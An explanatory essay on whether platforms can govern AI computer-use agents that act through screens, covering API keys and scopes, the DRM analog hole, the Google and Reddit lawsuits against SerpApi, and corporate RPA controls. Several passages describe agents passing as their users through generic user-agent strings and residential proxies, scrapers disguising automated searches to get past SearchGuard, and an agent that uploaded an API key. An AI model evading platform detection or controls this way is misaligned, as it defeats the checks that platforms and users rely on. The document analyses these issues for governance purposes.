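# Can platform controls govern AI agents that act through screens and keyboards?

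## How API controls work, and what changes when software uses the screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. It can fill in a tax form, book a class or buy groceries on a website. The user gives the agent its task. The agent provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, makes and runs the agent. The platform is whoever runs the website, app or service on which the agent acts, such as a shop, a bank or a social network.

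Platforms have dealt with outside software for decades, and many steer it towards an API (application programming interface), a channel for other programs with its own keys and rules. A computer-use agent instead uses the pages and buttons made for people, often in the account of someone who has already logged in, so the platform may mistake it for that person. Whether a platform's rules for programs still bind the agent depends on what each rule applies to.

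### What an API lets a platform control

An API request is a short message in a fixed format. For example, a program can ask a shop's server for the price of a product and get back a number instead of a web page with pictures and buttons. The platform, in this case the shop, decides which requests its API accepts. If the API accepts requests to check prices but not to place orders, programs cannot order anything through it.

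To use the API, a developer registers with the platform and receives a key, which is a long random string. The developer's program sends the key with each request, and the server looks it up to identify the program. Anyone with a copy of the key can use it, so developers have to keep it secret, but agents can be careless with it. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a set of test tasks for computer-use agents, describes an agent that uploaded a software project to the code-hosting service GitLab with an API key in one of its files.

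The key identifies the program, but the program usually acts for a particular customer, whom the platform must also identify. Under OAuth, a common standard, the customer logs in on the platform's own page, so the program never handles the password. The page lists the permissions, called scopes, that the program is requesting. Each scope covers a named kind of action, such as reading past orders or placing new ones. If the customer agrees, the platform gives the program a token, a second string that identifies this program as acting for this customer. The server refuses any request that goes beyond the granted scopes.

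A rate limit caps how many requests or actions one key, account or address can make in a given period. A program that exceeds it gets errors until the period ends. The server also logs each request with its key, so if a program copies the whole catalogue, the platform can identify the developer. It can then revoke the key, which stops the program at its next request, or revoke one customer's token, which stops the program for that customer only. The customer's own login keeps working in both cases. Developers must accept contract terms to get a key, for example on storing or reselling data, and the platform can enforce those terms quickly by revoking the key, without going to court.

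Scopes, per-program limits, useful logs and targeted revocation work only if requests include the program's name. When an agent controls a browser, the browser's requests normally don't include that name.

### The agent's loop

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, a study of seven AI agents that work in web browsers, break such an agent into a language model that plans, a set of tools that the model can call, and a system prompt, the standing instructions that steer it. The agent then runs in a loop:

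1. The agent's software captures the current state of the screen, as a screenshot, as the structure of the page, or as both.
2. It passes this to the model, along with the user's task and a record of the steps so far.
3. The model returns an action, such as "click at this position" or "type AA batteries".
4. The software turns the action into an input event, the signal a program receives for a click, tap, scroll or keystroke.
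5. The browser or app reacts, the software captures the new screen, and the loop starts again until the model ends the task or runs out of steps.

In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, the models worked from screenshots, with a three-second pause after each action and a limit of 500 steps. The Claude models used Anthropic's computer-use tool, while the others wrote commands for pyautogui, a Python library that moves the pointer and presses keys. Some set-ups let the model send several actions before the next screenshot, which is how Claude Opus 4.8 made about 482 tool calls per task in 103 steps.

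The platform sees little of what an agent does on the screen. On an ordinary website, the server receives only the requests that the page's code sends after a click, and these can be identical whether a person or a program clicked. But the page can run scripts that record pointer movements or typing speed, and the platform can search those records for signs of an agent.

Who could restrict an agent depends partly on what it captures in the first step. An agent that reads only pixels can work on anything that draws a picture on a screen, including old desktop programs. Other agents read the Document Object Model, the tree of headings, fields and buttons that a browser builds from a page's code. The model can then pick out the button labelled "Add to basket" without finding its position in an image. Hybrid agents use both pixels and page structure. Page structure has to come from the browser.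 Wang and colleagues explain that browsing agents' tools wrap either an automation framework such as Playwright or the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a channel Chrome offers for inspecting and controlling pages. A browser maker could narrow that access. A pixel-reading agent on the desktop depends instead on the operating system to let it read the screen and send input.

Where the agent runs also matters. A local agent is either an extension in the user's browser, like Claude for Chrome, or a browser itself, like OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Its traffic goes through the user's home connection. Its user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a site, is often the generic one used by browsers built on Chrome's code. In that case, a site can't use the IP address or the string to tell the agent from its user. When Wang and colleagues tried commercial bot detection from Cloudflare,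 a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic, it caught one of their seven agents.

A cloud agent runs on the provider's machines. Each of OpenAI's Dots, the personal agents it launched in September 2026, gets its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Meta's rival agent Muse works inside a private virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps each user's work separate, as Schenck reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026). Requests from such machines tend to come from data-centre addresses, which a platform can recognise and block with less risk of shutting out people at home. But a provider can disguise the address with a residential proxy, a relay that makes traffic appear to come from a household. XLANG Lab ran its tests on Amazon's cloud and sent all the web traffic through such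 a proxy.

### One order, placed two ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pack of AA batteries for less than $15 from a shop that offers an ordering API.

When an agent orders through a shop's API, its provider has already registered with the shop and holds a key. The user has linked an account and granted two scopes, one for searching the catalogue and one for placing orders. The agent sends a search request and gets back a list of products and prices. It then sends an order request with the number of its chosen product and the saved address. The server checks that the key is valid, the token belongs to this customer, the scopes cover ordering and the program is under its rate limit. It then checks stock and the card, and looks for signs of fraud. The shop logs the order as coming from this program on behalf of this customer. The two requests may take a few seconds in total.

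When the agent uses the screen, it works in a browser where the customer has already logged in. The login left a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to each request so that the server can recognise the account. The agent takes a screenshot of the page, clicks the search box, types, takes a screenshot of the results, scrolls past the sponsored products, opens one, adds it to the basket, goes to the checkout and clicks "Place order". That might take fifteen turns of the loop. At each turn, the page sends the server the same requests it would send if the customer were using it. The server finds a valid cookie, checks the stock, the card and signs of fraud, and logs the order as coming from the customer.

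| | Order through the API | Order through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls | The program, its developer and the customer | The customer's account, plus whatever the address and browser give away |
| Under which permission | The scopes the customer granted | Everything the logged-in session allows |
| At what speed | A count of requests for this program | A count for the account or address, mixed with the customer's own visits |
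| Key and scope checks | Apply | Do not apply |
| Rate limit | The program's cap | Only caps on accounts or addresses, which an agent at human pace may never reach |
| Revocation | Cancel the key or this customer's token | End the session or suspend the customer |
| Contract | The developer's agreement with the platform | The site's terms of use; the agent provider may have signed nothing with the platform |
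| Stock, card and fraud checks | Apply | Apply |

Losing scopes is probably the most serious change for the user. A session that can buy batteries can usually also show years of past orders, change the delivery address and start a return. The $15 ceiling exists only in the user's instruction and the agent's software, because the shop has nowhere to record it. For the shop, the more serious change is that it can no longer revoke the agent's access separately from the customer's. It can still suspend the account, but that shuts out both.

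A server's checks on an account apply whether a request comes through the API or the screen. If a ticket seller allows four seats per customer, an agent using the customer's account can buy no more than four. A bank's daily transfer limit applies to both the agent and the account's owner, and a site that requires the password again before changing an address requires it from both. Because these rules depend on the account and its activity, regardless of who makes the request, they are of little use to a platform that wants to serve the customer but refuse the agent.

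### Where a control can still sit

When an agent places an order through the screen, the order passes several points where someone could stop it, and the platform controls only some of them.

The agent provider is the first party that can stop an action, because the model's clicks pass through its software. It can train the model to refuse some tasks, or make the agent wait for the user's approval before a purchase. Meta runs a second agent called Sentinel beside Muse to help keep Muse from doing anything online that the user has not approved, according to Schenck. The provider also has the user's instruction, which makes it the obvious party to enforce the $15 ceiling. But these controls depend on the provider's good faith and competence, and some agents have no provider to enforce them. Wang and colleagues included two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, whose code a user can change.

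On the user's device, the operating system can control which programs may capture the screen or send input to other programs, and the browser can control which extensions run and what they may read. Companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft set those rules, and an online shop can't. A cloud agent's operating system and browser run on the provider's machines, so restrictions on the user's own phone or laptop don't affect it.

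The platform's control begins at the server, where it can count requests, look for signs of automation, ask agents to identify themselves, or show a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It can also cap an account's purchases, require a new login before a risky step, or suspend the account.

The customer's bank can also control an agent's purchases. It can ask the customer to confirm a purchase in the bank's app, or issue a card number with a low spending limit for the agent to use. These controls would enforce the $15 limit even if the shop and the agent provider had never dealt with each other. But they apply only when an agent spends money, not when it reads private messages or posts reviews.

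Finally, a platform can sue a user or an agent provider for breaching the site's terms or for unauthorised access to a computer. Lawsuits are slow and usually begin after the conduct has occurred. But a platform can sue even a provider that never asked for an API key and so has none for the platform to revoke.

### What agents can do now, and how many people have one

How much pressure these controls face depends on how well agents work, and agents work well on short tasks. The original OSWorld benchmark is close to solved. It gives agents desktop jobs that take a person about two minutes, similar in size to ordering batteries. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark team's official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. Models in that score's category get no extra feed of page elements and can't write code instead of clicking, so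 the score reflects skill with the screen itself.

Long tasks are harder for agents. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, finding receipts in an inbox, matching them to bank charges and filling in an old web portal, all while new emails arrive. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best model that June, Claude Opus 4.8, passed every checkpoint in 20.6% of tasks and, on average, 54.8% of the checkpoints in each task.

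Scores have risen since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. According to Steel.dev's tracker, these are partial scores on a subset of the tasks, so they can't be compared with the 20.6%. The tracker lists full-completion scores of 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for the latter. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced further gains in computer use.

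These OSWorld 2.0 figures measure what agents can do when no platform tries to stop them. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 web services for the tests, partly because live sites block bots.

Agents that can use a screen don't always do so. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, API calls and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between such methods and the graphical interface. Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a model that can work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs without a dedicated API integration for each. In *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*, the Chinese technology site Leiphone says that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra uses a service's API if there is one and operates the computer directly if there isn't. Part of that account is Leiphone's inference, since OpenAI has not published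 how the model selects a method. If the account is right, API controls may apply to only part of an agent's task.

The products have spread quickly. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers, having previously required a $100 plan, and extended them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

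The published figures, including the number of accounts, don't show how much of the agents' work goes through the screen, however. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, likens Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that connects to the user's email, calendar and health data, and a connection to an inbox or calendar commonly runs through an API, with a token and scopes. Other tasks are more likely to use the screen. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, writes that both products can use a person's logins, and Forlini writes that Dots browse the web and make purchases through any accounts the user lets them use. OpenAI tests its agents on finding and booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists, and many of the businesses involved in such tasks have a web page but no API. Some of what those millions of users ask for must therefore go through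 pages made for people.

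## Copy protection and the analog hole

Film studios faced an early version of this problem because any film that viewers can see can also be recorded with a camera. This gap in copy protection is called the analog hole. A page made for people seems to leave the same gap for computer-use agents, but the comparison holds better for reading a page than for acting on it.

### From the server to the screen

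A streaming service stores its films in encrypted form, so a copied file is useless without the key. When a subscriber presses play, the player requests that key from the service's licence server. The server checks the subscription and the device, then sends the key in a form that only a protected component of the device can unlock. That component decrypts the film and passes the pictures to the display hardware, where other programs can't access them. Engineers call this digital rights management (DRM).

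When a film travels by cable to a separate television, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts it. The player first checks that the television holds valid HDCP keys and is not on a list of revoked devices. The two devices then agree on a temporary key, which the player uses to encrypt the picture and the television uses to decrypt it just before showing it. To get HDCP keys, manufacturers must sign a licence that forbids them to build televisions that record the decrypted film. HDCP therefore controls access much as an API does, with a key for each device, a contract for its maker and a way to revoke access.

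But the television has to show an unencrypted picture, because people can't decrypt anything with their eyes. A camera pointed at the screen can record that picture without a key, and the camera's maker hasn't signed a copy protection license.

### Attempts to close the gap

People could record from speakers and screens long before DRM existed. The term "analog hole" came later, after studios and record companies began locking their digital files in the late 1990s and the unprotected analog output became an easy way to copy them. In 2002 the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade body, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that closing the hole was one of its goals. Proposals to do so mostly dealt with the analog sockets on players and set-top boxes, where a recorder could get a much cleaner copy than a camera pointed at a screen could.

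Macrovision, a copy-protection system for video tapes and later DVDs, adds pulses to the video signal. Most televisions ignore the pulses, but they disrupt a video recorder's automatic level control, so the copy comes out garbled. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 required manufacturers of analog video recorders to build machines that respond to these pulses. The law placed no such general requirement on makers of computers or other devices, and the rule lost its relevance as people stopped using video recorders.

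A watermark is a mark hidden in the picture or sound. It can survive re-recording because it is part of what the audience sees or hears. But it prevents copying or playback only if the recorder or player checks for it and stops, so someone has to require manufacturers to build in the check.

Attempts to legally require devices to enforce copy protection failed. Senator Ernest Hollings's Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act of 2002 would have required copy protection in nearly every device that handles digital media, but it never came to a vote. In December 2005, Representative James Sensenbrenner introduced the Digital Transition Content Security Act, which would have required devices that convert analog video to digital to detect and obey a watermark called VEIL. The MPAA praised the bill, but it went to a subcommittee in 2006 and got no further. The Federal Communications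 Commission had also required digital television receivers to obey a "broadcast flag" that limited copying, but a federal appeals court struck down that order in 2005, ruling that Congress had not given the commission this power over receivers.

Contracts worked better, because manufacturers need keys from the film industry to play its discs. Since 2012, Blu-ray licences have required new players to check soundtracks for a watermark. Licence terms also pushed manufacturers to drop analog video outputs. HDCP is still widely used, even though someone published its original master key in 2010. These contracts don't bind makers of ordinary cameras. In 2009 the MPAA recommended that teachers who needed film clips record a screen with a camcorder instead of breaking a DVD's encryption.

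### Windows that software cannot capture

Filming a screen is awkward, but software on the same device can copy it exactly and unnoticed. Operating systems therefore let an app exclude its window from capture. On Android, the developer sets the FLAG_SECURE flag, and the system leaves that window out of screenshots, screen recordings and non-secure displays. Banking and streaming apps commonly use it. An agent that works from screenshots gets a blank area where the app's buttons should be. The flag blocks capture of the image only, and access to the text and buttons behind it depends on other operating-system permissions.

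The messaging app Signal has used this kind of protection against Windows Recall, an operating system feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the images in a searchable database. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, withdrew it after a backlash over security and brought it back a year later. Users can choose which apps Recall captures, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has simply given us no other option*. But Microsoft gave developers no setting to hide an app from Recall without also blocking other screenshot programs, as jlund explained in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025), a post on Signal's blog. So in May 2025 Signal began setting a DRM flag on its Windows 11 app by default. The flag blanks the app's window for Recall and every other screenshot program. It works only on the user's own device, and the other person in a chat can still take screenshots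 on theirs, according to Signal's help page *Screen Security*.

Windows applies the flag to every program that captures the screen, regardless of its purpose. jlund acknowledges that screen readers, which speak text aloud, and magnifiers for people with poor sight may not work properly as a result. Signal lets users turn the protection off, with a warning and a confirmation step. But a user who turns it off to use a magnifier also exposes the window to Recall and to any agent that reads the screen.

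This is harder for a platform that wants to keep agents out against the user's wishes. If the platform lets users switch the protection off, they can do so for the agent, but if it doesn't, it may shut out people who depend on assistive tools. jlund wants operating-system vendors to let developers block built-in AI systems specifically, which would require treating an agent differently from a screen magnifier. Websites have even fewer options, because browsers let them protect video but not the text and buttons of an ordinary page.

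### The argument by analogy

The case for treating the screen as another analog hole has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever a person can see on a screen, software with the same view can see.
2. Whatever a person can do there, software with the same inputs can do.
3. So an interface that people can use cannot exclude software.

The first premise is nearly true, but an agent gets "the same view" only if someone supplies it. A window that blocks screen capture keeps agents on the user's own device from getting that view. A provider that controls the operating system on its cloud machines can usually supply it, at least for web pages.

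The second premise is becoming truer as agents improve at long tasks, but some tasks require more than a pointer and keyboard. A bank may ask for a fingerprint, or for a tap on a separate phone. An agent can't supply either without the user, so a platform can add such a step to make sure that a person takes part, though the step can't keep the agent from doing the rest of the task.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because being able to do something once does not mean being able to keep doing it. Copying a film takes only one success. Suppose a protection stops 95% of attempts. If 50 people try independently, the chance that at least one gets a copy is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. That copy can supply everyone else, and the studio cannot take it back.

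An agent that acts on an account has to keep returning to a server that receives every action and can refuse it. If the platform detects the agent in only 5% of visits, and closes the account when it does, the account has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of surviving 50 visits. A control this weak fails against copying, but it would end most agents' access within a few months if they visited once or twice a week. The platform may also be able to undo what the agent did, for example by cancelling an order before it ships.

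These sums assume that each visit gives the platform a fresh chance to detect the agent, which may be wrong. An agent that looks exactly like its user on the first visit may still do so on the fiftieth. The platform also has to avoid closing real customers' accounts by mistake, which limits how readily it can act on a suspicion. And some actions are as irreversible as copying. A platform can't unsend a message someone has read or retrieve private data an agent has passed on.

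Reading a page is closer to copying a film, but a collector often needs continued access. SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, runs automated Google searches and sells the results. Search results go out of date, so SerpApi has to keep returning to Google, and Google can keep changing its defences. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) describes several such changes. In September 2025 Google removed an option for fetching 100 results at once, so tools that track search rankings had to make ten requests instead of one. When DataForSEO, a data company, built a workaround, Google blocked it within five days. These changes have made collection slower and more expensive, and Google has also gone to court. But SerpApi is still in business, so Google's control of the server has not been decisive.

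### The legal backstop

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added through the DMCA, provides legal remedies when a technical protection fails. It forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools or services for doing so. Section 1201(b) separately forbids supplying tools that defeat measures protecting the copyright owner's rights, such as a limit on copying. A person can break the access rule without making an unlawful copy. Statutory damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

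Congress wrote the section with films and software in mind, and two lawsuits now test whether it also covers systems that keep programs off web pages. Both concern SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025 to stop automated collection of its search results. SearchGuard sends an unfamiliar visitor's browser a small piece of code to run. A person's browser normally passes this check without the person noticing, but programs that send searches in bulk typically fail it and get no results. Google says SearchGuard stopped SerpApi until SerpApi found ways to make its automated searches look human.

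Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025. Jenner & Block's *Google's Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201's Expansive Reach* identifies long-standing disagreements among courts over who may sue, what counts as a protection measure and what counts as circumvention. According to PPC Land, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sided with Google on the first and third questions in a July 20, 2026 order, holding that a company need not own the copyright to sue and that disguising automated searches as human ones could be circumvention.

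But she dismissed the suit. Many search results contain no copyrighted work, so she permanently dismissed the claims over those. Other results include licensed material, such as a photograph in the information box beside the links. Google had not shown that SearchGuard operated with the authority of that material's copyright owners, but she let Google try again on those claims.

Google amended its complaint on August 10, adding terms from its licences. According to Search Engine Journal, one term requires Google to make commercially reasonable efforts to protect a partner's content from outside access. On November 9 the judge dismissed the amended complaint too. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that she rejected all four of Google's proposed sources of permission, including its licence from the discussion site Reddit and its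 own privacy policy. Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) notes that the judge has not ruled that SerpApi's conduct is lawful. She gave Google until November 30 to amend again. If it did not, the case would end for good.

Reddit has done better in New York, where it sued SerpApi, the AI search company Perplexity and two other firms in October 2025. It alleged that they bypassed SearchGuard to take Reddit posts from Google's results. By early August 2026 the court had let most of the DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. The two companies had argued that SearchGuard can't "control access" to posts that any person can read in a browser. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house to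 residents but not to other visitors. But the court dismissed the section 1201(b) claim because SearchGuard controls who can access the posts, not what they do with them afterwards.

The two courts have reached different results on the same system, partly because Reddit described the terms of its agreement with Google, which Google had not done in its first complaint. The courts also seem to differ on how much permission is enough. The New York court accepted that a copyright owner can authorise access controls in general, without approving SearchGuard by name, while the California court was not persuaded by Google's account of its Reddit licence. Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so neither court has found SerpApi or Perplexity liable.

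Critics object to using section 1201 in this way. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, sees the suits as part of a wider effort to charge for access to the open web. Google argues in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* that SerpApi takes and resells content that Google pays to license, and overrides websites' instructions to crawlers. The size of the possible penalties also shows how badly the section fits. According to Novaknown, SerpApi calculates that the $200 minimum, applied to Google's own count of automated searches, comes to $7.06 trillion.

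Google's customers also have few official alternatives. Novaknown reports that Google's Custom Search API has a limit of 10,000 queries a day, accepts no new customers and will close on January 1, 2027. Customers pay SerpApi about $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches, against Google's $5, because Google won't sell them the volume they need. Closing an API can therefore push programs towards pages made for people, where the platform has less control over them.

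For computer-use agents, the New York ruling is the more important one so far. The court rejected the idea that a page open to people must legally be open to software. It also treated Perplexity as a possible circumventor in its own right, because Perplexity allegedly ran the searches itself, and a court might apply similar reasoning to an agent provider. But section 1201 concerns access to copyrighted works, and an agent that orders batteries or cancels a booking is not usually trying to access a copyrighted work. To stop such actions, a platform has to rely on other law, such as its contract with the user or the computer-access law that Amazon used against Perplexity.

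## Robotic process automation inside companies

Long before AI agents could operate screens made for people, companies were using robotic process automation (RPA), scripted software that does office work through the screens employees use. A company that runs RPA usually owns the robot and the account it logs in with, so it has far more control over the robot than a film studio has over a camera or Google has over SerpApi. Even so, some organisations have neglected the controls they wrote.

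### How a software robot works

The "robot" in robotic process automation (RPA) is a program. *Attended Versus Unattended Remote Automation* (Trupin, 2022) describes RPA as a series of instructions that drive an application through simulated keyboard and mouse entry. RPA is mostly useful where an application has no API, or its API lacks a function the company needs.

To build a script, someone records an employee doing the task or lays out the steps in an editor. A script that enters invoices into an old purchasing system might open the next email, copy the supplier's name and the amount, type them into the matching fields and press "Save". If-then rules handle the cases the builder foresaw, for example by passing any invoice above £5,000 to a person.

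A script's main difficulty is finding the right field. Like an agent that reads page structure, it can often look up the field named "Amount" in a list of the window's buttons and fields. That works even if the field moves, but it can break if a developer renames the field. If the script has no such list, as with a remote desktop that arrives as a picture, it searches the screen for a stored image of the label and clicks beside it. A new font can make this fail. Older tools were even more fragile. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) quotes a director at the RPA vendor Blue Prism who recalls that early "screen scrapers" replayed a recording word for word and failed if anybody touched the screen.

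An attended robot runs on an employee's computer while the employee is there and starts when the employee triggers it, for instance by pressing a key combination to have it update a customer's address. In its licensing guidance, Microsoft classes every other robot as unattended. Unattended robots often have their own virtual machines and run overnight, but they don't have to. If ten people in a personnel department each set up a robot to send reports from their own desktops at midnight, Microsoft counts all ten as unattended.

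### The robot that looked like an intruder

In 2010 the British mobile operator Telefónica O2 tried RPA on two routine jobs: moving a customer's number to a new SIM card and applying credits to accounts. Blue Prism's consultants set up the robot with its own login and password. It processed so many transactions so quickly that O2's fraud and security team took it for an intruder and traced it to Wayne Butterfield, the head of back-office services. He had not told the IT department about the trial and was nearly fired.

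The robot had a valid login and was doing ordinary work, but its speed revealed that it was automated. Because it was operating inside one company, the security team could also find the person responsible and ask what the robot was doing.

O2 kept the robots, and by April 2015 it had more than 160, which handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35% of the back office's work. Three employees had automated 15 processes. O2 had also tested a conventional system that did not work through the screens, and it automated SIM swaps successfully too. But that system needed software developers, and O2 expected it to take up to three years to pay for itself, compared with ten months for RPA. A company may therefore automate work through the screen because it costs less, even when it controls the underlying systems.

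Lacity and colleagues report a three-year return of 650% to 800% from RPA. Blue Prism sponsored their research, and auditors have found some other claims about RPA badly inflated. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development reported that 14 robots were saving 13,644 hours of work a year, but its inspector general found seven robots saving 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023).

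O2's robots also made mistakes that a person would probably have caught. Some customers were so keen on a new iPhone that they preordered it several times, and a robot sent them several phones. No access control would have prevented this, because the robot was allowed to process each order. O2 had to add what Butterfield called "common sense" rules, which nobody had needed to write down for people.

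### How companies control their robots

A company that runs many robots usually gives each one a separate account, so that the logs show which robot did what. Under the principle of least privilege, the account has access only to the systems its script needs. An encrypted store, often called a vault, holds the password and supplies it at login, so the script doesn't have to contain it. A central scheduler assigns jobs to robots and sets when they run, so it can also limit the volume of jobs or pause them all. O2 used a "lead" virtual machine for this, which worked with 20 robots but failed when the number quadrupled. A named employee is responsible for each robot, checks its logs and retires it when the company no longer needs it.

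Many controls on a software robot fail if it uses an employee's login. If a robot works through a payments clerk's account, the system records its payments as the clerk's, so an auditor can't tell which of them made a mistake. The robot can also open everything the clerk can. It may stop when the clerk changes the password, and if the clerk leaves, the company has to choose between breaking the robot and keeping a former employee's account active. Sharing logins also creates a fraud risk, because many companies require one person to enter a payment and another to approve it. A robot with both people's logins can do both steps while the records show two people.

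When Microsoft (2020) announced a licence for automation under non-human accounts, it said that using ordinary user accounts instead was not best practice. But it hasn't banned this use, and its documentation for unattended RPA still lists a regular user account among the options.

A good policy does not guarantee good control either. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, had 119 active robots in December 2022. Its policy required alerts when a robot handled more data than authorised, a weekly review of each robot's logs and a yearly review of its security. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), a report by the GSA Office of Inspector General, found that GSA did none of this. The employees who ran the robots were supposed to review the logs but had never received access to them.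 Managers told the auditors that many of the policy's requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 GSA deleted all three requirements.

GSA was also slow to withdraw access when it retired robots. It missed its own 14-day deadline for removing access for 55 of the 56 custodians assigned to 24 retired robots. Seven of them kept access to a robot for almost ten months, although it had handled sensitive personal data. The GSA Office of Inspector General described a risk of exposure but did not report a leak. GSA accepted the recommendations but disputed part of the criticism, saying its controls made it technically impossible for a robot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed.

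### Licences as a control

Many software vendors charge for each person who uses a program, so a company that replaced fifty clerks with one robot could try to pay for a single user. Vendors wrote contracts that ruled this out. The best-known court case on the issue did not involve a robot.

The drinks company Diageo ran its manufacturing, stock and finances on software from SAP, a German business software company. Diageo's fees depended on the number of "Named Users", and by November 2015 it had paid between £50 million and £61 million, according to RPC's *Software licensing* (2017). Diageo also had two newer systems, Connect for its customers and Gen2 for its sales staff, built on technology from SAP's rival Salesforce. Both exchanged data with the SAP software through a connecting program called SAP PI. SAP argued that the people using these systems were indirectly using its software,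 and claimed another £54.5 million in fees. Those people included 5,800 customers, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court rules for SAP against Diageo in indirect licensing case*.

In 2017 the High Court in London held Diageo liable, rejecting its argument that a licence for SAP PI covered access to the rest of SAP's software. According to Hunton & Williams' *Heightened Audit Risk for Users of mySAP ERP* (2017), the key factor was whether the newer systems could do their jobs without interacting with SAP's. SAP claimed more than £54 million, but the court did not rule on the amount, as RPC's *Licensees beware* explains. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* (2026) wrongly states that the judge ruled Diageo owed that sum.

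The same reasoning could cover a robot that enters orders for people who never log in. Those people are hard to count, though, and in 2018 SAP introduced an alternative called Digital Access. E3 Magazine notes that it charges for indirect use based on how many documents of certain types are created. The count is the same whether a person, a script or an AI agent creates them.

Microsoft's unattended licence covers one physical or virtual machine, so a company that processes 10,000 emailed invoices a month on five virtual machines needs five of these licences, plus licences for the automation software. A robot may not do work on behalf of a person who has no licence. A licence gives the company a reason to keep count of its robots and gives the vendor a contract to enforce, but it doesn't stop a robot from paying the wrong supplier.

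### New terms for AI agents

Vendors rewrote these terms in 2026 as customers began to connect AI agents. Microsoft's rule on "multiplexing" stops customers from putting many people behind one connection to save on licences. In May, Microsoft widened the rule by replacing its closed list of technologies with open-ended wording. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms May 2026* (2026), if an agent connects to Microsoft 365 for ten employees, all ten need licences.

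The same month, Microsoft launched Agent 365, a system for managing a company's agents. According to Licensing School, it gives every agent its own identity and ties the agent to a human owner, user, sponsor or manager. This restores two of the standard controls on robots. Microsoft (2026) still ties the licence to a person, requiring one for anyone who uses agents with the premium features. But according to its documentation, Microsoft also charges by use for the cloud computers it offers for computer-use agents.

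SAP went further in an API policy published in April. SAP (2026) prohibits customers from connecting its APIs to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes it has endorsed, and it may throttle or suspend customers who break the rules. According to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), an SAP user group's account of a webinar, SAP acted because more and more bots were reaching protected systems with valid credentials, and agents that lacked context were making many extra calls by trial and error. In some products, SAP had to throttle certain customers to keep the service working for others.

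Techzine sees SAP's API policy as an attempt to push customers towards Joule, SAP's own assistant, and contrasts it with Salesforce and ServiceNow, which had just opened their platforms to outside agents. DSAG, the German-speaking user group, objects in *New SAP API Policy* that the document's contractual status is unclear. Techzine's claim that outside agents may no longer use SAP's APIs is too strong, since the policy contains an exception. SAP (2026) tells customers in slides that they may use any AI platform that connects through an endorsed route, and that it will talk to them before restricting anything. Tredger (2026) reports in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* that in October SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, again described the strategy as open.

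One of those routes is a gateway that gives each agent its own credentials, limited to certain tools, and lets the customer trace what each agent does. These are familiar API controls. The policy covers APIs and related data interfaces but doesn't mention agents that click through SAP's screens. A customer who finds the gateway too expensive might try the screens instead, but other licence terms would still apply, and the agent would still need an account from the customer's own administrators.

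### Fixed scripts and agents that plan

A fixed script is easier to control than an agent because someone can read it before it runs. If the invoice robot opens only two screens, its account needs access to only those two, and a visit to any other screen means something has gone wrong. An agent works out its steps as it goes. The company can test the agent but can't list every step in advance, so it has to grant access to whatever the agent might reasonably need. When a button disappears, a script typically stops with an error, while an agent looks for another way. That makes agents more useful, but a missing button no longer works as a barrier. But an agent might also have noticed that a customer who ordered three iPhones probably wanted one.

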